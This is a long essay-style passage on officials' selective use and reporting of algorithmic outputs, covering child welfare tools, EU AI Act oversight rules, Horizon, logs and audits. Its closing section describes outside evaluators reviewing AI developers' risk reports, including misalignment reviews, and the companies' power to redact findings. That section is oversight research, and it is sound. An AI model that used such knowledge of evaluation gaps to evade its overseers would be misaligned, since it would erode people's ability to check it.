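De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of the errors were small and that staff could look up the records the tool had misread. Many staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score, or officials who see only the score, might catch far fewer errors.

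These results are good evidence that staff had useful information, but they don't rule out selective adherence. A worker might read the file, make up their mind and then follow the score only if it matches their decision. If they read files well, they will reject wrong scores more often than correct ones. Selective adherence does less harm when the worker's prior belief comes from the file than when it comes from a stereotype.

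### What happened to the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the same office's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or higher. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

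The county then supplied corrected data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analyzed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gap was 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff using it, so the main finding held. However, the tool had been more accurate than the staff in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) and was slightly less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

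The narrower gap is hard to interpret without a clear result on accuracy, because staff would also narrow it by disagreeing with the tool for reasons unrelated to race. For example, if they had followed the tool's rule in 40% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have fallen from 17.9 points to about 7.2.

The original figures suggest that something like this accounts for much of the change. Staff declined to investigate about 31% of the Black children whom the rule would have flagged and about 35% of the white children, so they were no more likely to override a high score for a Black child. The gap narrowed because the tool gave more Black children high scores, which left more of them for staff to override. More of those Black children were also in the mandatory group, where overriding took extra effort, so their lower override rate isn't evidence that staff were biased.

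The 13 staff whom Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed in 2021 gave sensible reasons for disagreeing with the tool. Many said it gave families high scores for using public services and gave too little weight to what the caller had alleged. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no point in investigating the family. Some staff said they deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome", which fits the figures well.

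It is also unclear whether the tool changed the gap. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 afterwards, so staff may largely have carried on as before. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, provides better evidence. It found that giving staff access to a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The tool seems to have improved their decisions, perhaps because they relied on a low score instead of a stereotype.

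Kawakami (2022) also describes how staff at the Allegheny office sometimes left a relative out of a family's record, ran the score, then put the relative back and ran it again. This resembles what the Virginia pretrial officer did in trying different answers to see which recommendation came out, but the Allegheny staff were trying to learn how the tool worked. The county had told them very little about it, to stop them from manipulating the score.

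### What experiments can show about motive

We can't tell from a judge's file how the judge would have treated the same defendant with a different score or name. In their experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could change only the surname in a file. Köbis and colleagues knew every die roll, so they could identify false reports with certainty. When an officer records odd jobs as employment, no one can be certain whether the record is false.

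Even so, an experiment can identify a motive in a group without showing which people had it. If the effect of the Moroccan surname was real, about 70% of the participants who let Ms El Amrani go would also have done so if she had a Dutch surname, but their answers don't distinguish them from the rest.

Experiments also leave out much of what shapes official decisions. No participant had worked with the same tool for years or had a manager who could overrule a release, as managers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement could. Field studies such as those in Allegheny County include these conditions, but researchers can't control who sees which score.

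Participants in the teacher and risk-score experiments also did not have to justify their choice to someone who couldn't see the score, which is when selective reporting happens. Researchers could study it by giving officials invented cases with randomly chosen scores and asking them to write reasons for a supervisor. If officials made the same decisions whatever the score, but mentioned it mainly when it agreed with them, they would be using it to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

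## Laws that rely on a human to review the machine

Many laws let officials use software in serious decisions as long as a person can reject its output. Experiments suggest that reviewers sometimes correct a machine's mistakes and sometimes introduce new ones, but lawmakers have tended to count on the corrections. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US proposals, from the White House's national AI framework to state bills. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in decisions made with AI, though their rules are less specific than the European Union's.

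### What the EU's AI Act asks of the reviewer

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in policing, migration, courts and hiring. Article 14 tells providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, says the overseer must be able to:

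- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

This would help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much, but it does little about one who follows the machine only when it suits them, or who shapes its output. Under the Act, the US immigration officers who readily overrode advice to release people, but hardly ever advice to detain them, could have said they were using their power to override. Article 14 would not have required them to give reasons.

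Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in street camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested people after face recognition searches, so a waiver could remove the second check where people most need it.

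The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Those that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a criminal case. More than six months passed between the search and Kimberlee Williams's time in jail, so a log kept only that long could have been deleted before her lawyers knew to ask for it. The police also did not control the log, because an outsider had run the search.

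Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires police who run face recognition on recorded images to document each use in the case file, which would make it harder to attribute a match to "investigative means". Regulators can request that record, but the article gives defendants no such right. It also requires deployers of most high-risk systems to inform the people affected by their decisions, but for police it defers to a separate directive, which lets countries delay or restrict what suspects are told.

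The right to an explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, comes closest to covering how an official used the machine. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An honest reply can still be wrong if the person giving it does not know how the machine was used. The acting head of the US humanities agency, for example, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling grants in his name.

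### Predicting crime "solely" from a profile

The AI Act, as worded on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page, also bans assessments of a person's risk of committing a crime that are "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, anything considered besides the profile must make a real, substantial and meaningful contribution to the assessment. A human signature alone should therefore not be enough to escape the Act's ban. Deployers should document how they decided.

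Even so, the ban would not cover much of the predictive policing in Chicago and Los Angeles. Maps like PredPol's fall outside it because they don't profile anyone. Chicago's first list would probably have fallen outside it too, because it predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill. The points system in Los Angeles is much closer to what the ban describes. Although officers there often suggested the names themselves, their hunches would not count as verifiable facts.

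The word "already" means that the facts have to come before the prediction. An officer could instead see a high score, search the files for an incident that fits, and present that incident as the starting point, and only dated records would reveal this.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

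| Rule | What it assumes about people | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: ban on some crime predictions | They start from facts and use the prediction as support | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14: human oversight | They will use their powers to correct the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26: deployers' duties | They will keep usable records and choose capable overseers | Same dates as Article 14 |
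| Article 86: right to an explanation | They know the system's role and will describe it truthfully | 2 August 2026, but possibly unusable until December 2027 |

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

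If a public authority's system is on the market before the new rules start, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A police force could therefore use an existing risk tool for more than three years from now without meeting the oversight requirements.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need proper training under Article 26.

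Regulators could enforce the ban on crime prediction from August 2025. About a year after the bans in Article 5 took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action under them.

### SCHUFA and the nominal human step

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that people have no real part in. Its Article 22 covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the individual never objects. The GDPR allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, and does not cover police investigations.

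An organisation could use the second condition to avoid the law by having an employee approve each result, since it can then say that the decision was not solely automated. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up a human review department, without seriously considering whether they should use the technology.

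Splitting the work between two organisations can have the same effect. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. SCHUFA could say that it only supplied information, and the bank could say that its own staff had decided, so nobody had made an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that treating the score as mere preparation would risk "circumventing Article 22".

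The judgment's test depends on what the human step contributes, which is a clear improvement on checking only whether a human step exists. But the judgment does not specify how much reliance counts as strong. It covers a bank whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but it might not cover one whose staff approve one in five of those applicants, even if they choose whom to approve without reading the files.

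Agreement between people and scores does not prove that people relied on the scores. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges agreed with the recommendation almost as often when they had not seen it. A court that saw only a high rate of agreement could conclude that an official had deferred to the score when the official had already decided. Article 22 would then apply, which would benefit the person affected, but the court would also be endorsing the official's excuse that the score had made the decision.

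### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who worked on the experiment with bail decisions and home improvement loans, thinks these laws have a deeper problem, because the evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can.

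If Green is right, the rules may be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can answer doubts about a flawed tool by promising that an official will catch its mistakes, which makes the tool look acceptable without fixing it. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official for failing to intervene. Unlike in agency laundering, the blame moves from the institution to an employee with little power.

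Green would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

Green's claim about human ability faces good objections. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. In Wisconsin, automatically following bail recommendations would have been worse than leaving the decisions to judges. The Dutch data protection authority, which the Future of Privacy Forum cites, argues that human intervention makes decisions more careful and can prevent unintended discrimination if it is more than symbolic.

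These replies show that human oversight can work, but not that it works wherever a law requires it. The Allegheny staff had records to check the scores against. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* acknowledges that people sometimes catch errors, but reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It recommends that the law require tests of human oversight, which would provide evidence similar to what Green asks for.

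Some faults are also nearly impossible for a reviewer to see from a single case. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. Institutional review is better suited to finding such faults, but the agency that wants the tool would be supplying the evidence for it.

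### An experiment with discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

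The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

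Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With advice from the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With advice from the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the warning was not enough to cancel the model's influence. Article 14 also relies on overseers being aware of a problem. Still, even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation.

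Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But they also found that personal preferences influenced choices just as much without a model, so this may not be selective adherence. A manager who prefers men will often agree with a model that tends to recommend men, even if the manager ignores it.

The experiment may also underestimate what a determined overseer could do. The professionals' pay gave them no reason to correct discrimination, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the researchers' data (about 91–92% compared with 84.5%). But real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override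 the AI. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### The English presumption that computers work

The EU's rules rely on someone to question the machine, whereas criminal courts in England and Wales assume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 statute allowed computer evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule in 1997, and the presumption that computers work properly replaced it in 2000. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

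A defendant needs access to information about the software to meet even this seemingly low requirement. The Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon in branches run by sub-postmasters, who were responsible for the money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as evidence of theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters because of faults in the software.

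Presuming that software usually works is little help in judging whether a particular shortfall is real. Suppose that out of 10,000 branches, ten have a real shortfall because of a dishonest manager and ten others show a false one because of a software fault. The software is right about 99.9% of the branches, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that relied on Horizon's figures also decided what defendants could learn about them. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office knew that Horizon had serious reliability problems but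 failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants, and told courts that the system was robust. Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

The presumption was only part of the problem, because the Post Office also withheld records of Horizon's known faults. With those records, many defendants could probably have shown that Horizon might be wrong, and the Post Office would then have had to prove its case. The presumption made the concealment more effective because defendants had to produce the evidence being withheld from them. Restoring the 1984 rule would shift that burden to the accuser, but a court might still have to rely on the accuser's account of how well the system worked.

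In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and gave Horizon and automated fraud detection as examples. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also counted breathalyser readings as recorded evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement.

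The Starmer government issued the call for evidence, which closed on 15 April 2025, and left office in 2026. The official page still says that a summary of the responses will follow "in due course".

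## Ways to check that machine outputs are reported faithfully

Sub-postmasters who wanted to show that Horizon was faulty depended on the Post Office for the records. A good safeguard removes this dependence on the operator, either by stopping the operator from shaping an output or by leaving evidence that others can examine. Most safeguards cover only one stage between the first input and the final report, so an operator can often shape the result at a stage that nobody checks.

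### Blind operation and blind tests

A blind procedure withholds information from the operator that could influence the output. At a traffic stop, a colleague could ask a dog handler to check three parked cars without saying which one the police suspect. The handler might still cue the dog, but not towards the suspect's car in particular. The classic evidence for this remedy is the horse Clever Hans, who failed to answer questions when nobody present knew the answer.

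Blind operation takes time and people. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police can't prolong a traffic stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion. The handler is also sometimes the officer who made the stop, so no one can hide the suspicion from them.

Blind testing measures accuracy but does not protect any particular case. An analyst handles a case whose answer the tester knows, ideally without realising that it is a test. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center put 973 such samples into its ordinary casework. Hundl and colleagues (2020) reported that analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. Laboratories can therefore hide tests well, although staff have to invent convincing cases and keep them separate from real ones. A good result would still be weak evidence of how an analyst behaves under pressure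 from a detective, unless the invented case included similar pressure.

A blind procedure would suit the searches for extra gunshots that police request. The company could give the recording to a second reviewer, mixed in with recordings that nobody had questioned, without mentioning the request. But blinding the reviewer doesn't affect what happens to the result afterwards. If the reviewer finds no extra shot, the police can still leave that out of their report.

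### Sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners eventually have to compare the crime-scene evidence with the suspect's, so they can't work entirely blind. Sequential unmasking controls the order in which they see information. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene sample alone and records a judgment. A case manager then releases the suspect's sample, followed by any context the examiner needs, and the examiner records each change of opinion with a reason. A suspect's confession has no bearing on the analysis, so it should never reach the examiner.

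Krane and colleagues proposed the method for DNA in 2008, and Itiel Dror and colleagues extended it to fingerprints and other comparisons in 2015. Dror's earlier experiments are part of the evidence for it. In a 2006 experiment, five fingerprint experts each unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told each expert that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the Madrid train bombings. One expert still called the prints a match, three said they came from different people, and one could not decide.

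That story was unusually strong, since it told the experts that the answer was wrong. A second experiment used more ordinary context, such as a suspect's confession or an alibi. Six experts re-examined eight pairs each and changed six of their 48 earlier decisions. Two of those changes involved pairs with no added context, so some of the inconsistency came from the difficulty of the task. In a larger British study, Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 experts the same poor-quality print with a story about either a murder or a forgery. Many of those who read about the murder said it had affected them, but their conclusions were no different from the forgery group's. The experts knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

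These experiments are all about the problem, so they are weaker evidence that the remedy works. Better support comes from a 2011 experiment by Dror and colleagues, in which examiners marked different numbers of features in a crime-scene print depending on whether a suspect's print lay beside it. An examiner who marks the features before seeing the suspect's print can't be influenced in this way, or at least has to leave a record of any change.

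The method needs a case manager, and a small laboratory may not have anyone to spare for the role. It also fails if the first judgment is so vague that any later conclusion fits it. A clear print from a suspect can help an examiner notice a detail that really is in the blurred one and correct the first judgment, so the 2015 version allows revisions but requires the examiner to document them.

### Writing down a view before seeing the output

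Judges and caseworkers could enter a provisional decision before the software shows them a score. The record would then contain the first view, the score and the final decision. A judge who had already written "release" could not later present a low score as the reason for that decision.

Over many cases, records of judges' provisional decisions, made before they see the score, would also show selective adherence. Suppose a judge initially disagrees with the score in 40 cases. If the judge gives way in 15 of the 20 where the score is harsher but only one of the 20 where it is more lenient, the judge is following the score almost only when it is harsher. There might be a good explanation, such as the judge being less sure of the provisional decisions that were lenient. Asking for a confidence rating with each provisional decision would help to test this. In Wisconsin, researchers had to withhold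 scores from some judges to learn how often they would have agreed with them anyway. Provisional decisions would provide a similar baseline for every judge.

There is some evidence that people think harder if they make their own decision before seeing an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting the advice, with 199 participants. Together these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy officials might well resent them.

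Officials who must record a provisional decision before seeing a score can defeat the check by entering the same decision every time. Sincere officials may become attached to the view they recorded and ignore a score that should have changed it. Kentucky judges, who decided bail by phone in a few minutes, would probably have had little time to form a first view worth recording.

### Fixing inputs, prompts and thresholds in advance

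An operator who has committed to one configuration can't keep adjusting it until it gives a convenient output. Committing to a configuration for a language model means fixing the prompt, the model version and the number of runs. For a risk tool like Virginia's, it means defining terms such as "employed" precisely enough that two officers would make the same entry.

Medical research has used preregistration for longer than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large US-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two of 25 trials did. Improvements in ordinary care may explain part of the drop, because they made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, but registration very likely contributed too.

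The main drawback is rigidity, which is a problem if the software has a fault or the first prompt turns out to be ambiguous. Operators need a way to make changes and record their dates. After each change, they should rerun all the earlier cases, not only the ones with unwelcome answers.

Committing to a criterion in advance does not fix a bad one. Justin Fox could have registered in advance his question about whether a humanities grant related "at all" to DEI, followed it exactly and still cancelled the same grants. US immigration officers all used the same software after headquarters removed its option to recommend release. In both cases, someone other than the operator would have had to review the question or the software settings before anyone used them.

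### Logs that reveal deletions

A log of every run, including the discarded ones, makes it much harder to report only the convenient outputs. Each entry should identify the case, the user, the time, the inputs, the settings and the output. To make the log tamper-evident, the system can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any record into a short string that changes unpredictably if the record changes:

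$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the record of run *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is its hash, which also depends on the previous run's hash. If someone deletes run 412, every later hash changes. The operator could recalculate them all, so the system has to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a court. The company Surety has used a public version of this since the 1990s, printing hashes in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*.

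The mathematics is reliable, but it protects only what enters the log. A detective can run a search through a friend in another department, as someone on the bank's email list did in Kimberlee Williams's case. An official can try ten prompts on a personal account and run the best one at work. Having the supplier's server create the log prevents some of these workarounds, though the supplier may have its own reasons to protect a customer. The log also preserves false entries, such as one about someone's job, as securely as true ones.

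Logs cost little to store but can endanger privacy, because a record of every face search includes many people whom police never suspected of anything. But deleting the logs early removes the evidence needed to check whether outputs were reported faithfully, and the six-month minimum in EU law does little to prevent this.

### Sending the output directly to the people who need it

The system could also send its output to the court, the defence or the person affected when it sends it to the operator. If a detective then called a list of possible matches an "identification", the judge would still have the list. Direct disclosure is the most obvious remedy for the police reports that left out face recognition. The evidence for it comes mostly from individual cases, such as Silvon Simmons's.

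Raw outputs are easy to misread. Michael Williams's lawyers misread the gunshot records when they compared the addresses but not the coordinates. A judge could mistake a similarity score of 0.92 for a 92% chance of guilt. The recipient needs someone to explain the output, ideally someone who doesn't work for the police, but many defendants can't pay for this help.

If the system sends only the final output, the operator can still rerun it until it gives a convenient one, so direct disclosure works best together with the log. Courts would also have to protect the other people on a candidate list, perhaps by showing their photographs only to lawyers.

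### What an auditor can learn from 1,000 runs

An audit compares what a system produced with what people reported. Suppose a police unit runs a system 1,000 times in a year, and 300 of the outputs support a search. The unit's files report 200 of those 300 outputs and none of the other 700.

| Output | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a search | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Does not support a search | 0 | 700 | 700 |
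| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The auditor can infer from the reports alone only that the unit ran the system at least 200 times and that at least 200 outputs supported a search. The files would look the same if the unit had run the system exactly 200 times and every output had supported a search. With an invoice for 1,000 runs, the auditor would know that 800 outputs were missing. But those 800 could all support a search or all oppose one, so the share of supportive outputs could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

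The full log shows that 30% of the outputs were supportive, and that the unit reported two-thirds of these and none of the other 700. If staff had picked 200 outputs at random, the chance that all of them would be supportive is less than one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

This proves that reporting depended on the output, but the unit may have had an innocent rule. If each run concerned a different car and officers wrote a report only when they searched one, all 700 missing outputs could belong to drivers whose cars were not searched. The 100 supportive outputs without a report might be cases where officers overrode the output because they had good reasons not to search, or searches that nobody wrote up.

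Now suppose the 1,000 runs covered only 200 cars, five runs each, and each file reports one supportive output. The totals are the same, but on average each file leaves out three or four outputs that did not support the search. A judge who read those files would badly overestimate the evidence against the drivers. The auditor needs a case number for every run and a list of the searches officers made to tell the two situations apart.

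Even someone who reads the full log can't tell whether the outputs were right, and by then it is usually too late to check what was in the cars.

Auditors may not have time to check every entry. If a unit had reported everything except 20 contrary outputs, a random sample of 50 entries from the log of 1,000 would miss all 20 about 35% of the time. A sample of 140 would cut that to about 5%. The unit must not know beforehand which entries the auditor will choose.

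An audit also needs consequences. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes the researchers had registered. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about each of these trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

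### The cost of tighter control

Operators sometimes override an output because it is wrong. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County were right to distrust many of the faulty scores they saw, and a rule that punished overrides would have made them follow more of those scores. Even a log can have this effect if managers use it to count overrides, and such a count would not have identified the better judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study.

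Tighter control over officers' final decisions may also lead them to use their discretion when entering data instead, and Virginia's 15% limit on overrides could have this effect. It therefore seems better to record overrides without capping them, and to judge them by their reasons and, where possible, their results. Auditors should recheck a random sample of inputs against the original interviews or documents, and look for scores bunched just below a cut-off and answers that officers changed after seeing the recommendation. Some repeated runs are innocent, as when Allegheny staff ran the tool twice to learn how it worked. Agencies could give staff a practice version with invented families, so that their experiments don't affect real cases or look like manipulation in the log.

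### When AI developers report their own test results

The companies that build AI models usually choose the tests, run them and write the public account of the results. An outsider who reads only that account is in much the same position as the auditor who has only the 200 reports. Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators see more than the public account.

One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". This was only one answer and may well have been a slip, but METR also criticised the survey's small sample and wording. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion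 because of other evidence, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate to establish it.

A later report allows a closer comparison between public and private versions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain it was.

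METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have made this comparison themselves.

### What the evaluators may publish

The terms of outside reviews have changed quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions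 after receiving its comments.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not release everything itself because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved in and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of what EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) called "certain sensitive findings".

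METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

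Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews, and involved no payment from Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

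METR's table is better than no disclosure, much as knowing about the 800 missing outputs is better than having only the 200 reports. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently, so readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement because METR has less reason to make Anthropic look good, though it depends on Anthropic for future access.

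OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for further access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two disagree, Transluce can complain to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

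Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

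| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | An internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Reported that there were no redactions |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | That redactions were made, and whether findings depended on them |
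| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and staff | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed staff statements | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected conclusions |

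Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI projects but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce also describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic both give evaluators access voluntarily and could end the arrangements or offer worse terms next time.

A company can shape what the public learns through redaction, and also by choosing which models and training runs an evaluator can examine. OpenAI, for example, selected its largest recent run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for METR to assess. That was a sensible choice, and METR can set its own priorities within the run. But an evaluator who sees one complete run can't tell whether the company's other runs went worse. A list of all the runs, even without their contents, would at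 least show how many were left out.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising concerns. Continuous access would make it harder for a company to prepare for a visit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that good access may achieve little if the findings do not influence decisions about development.

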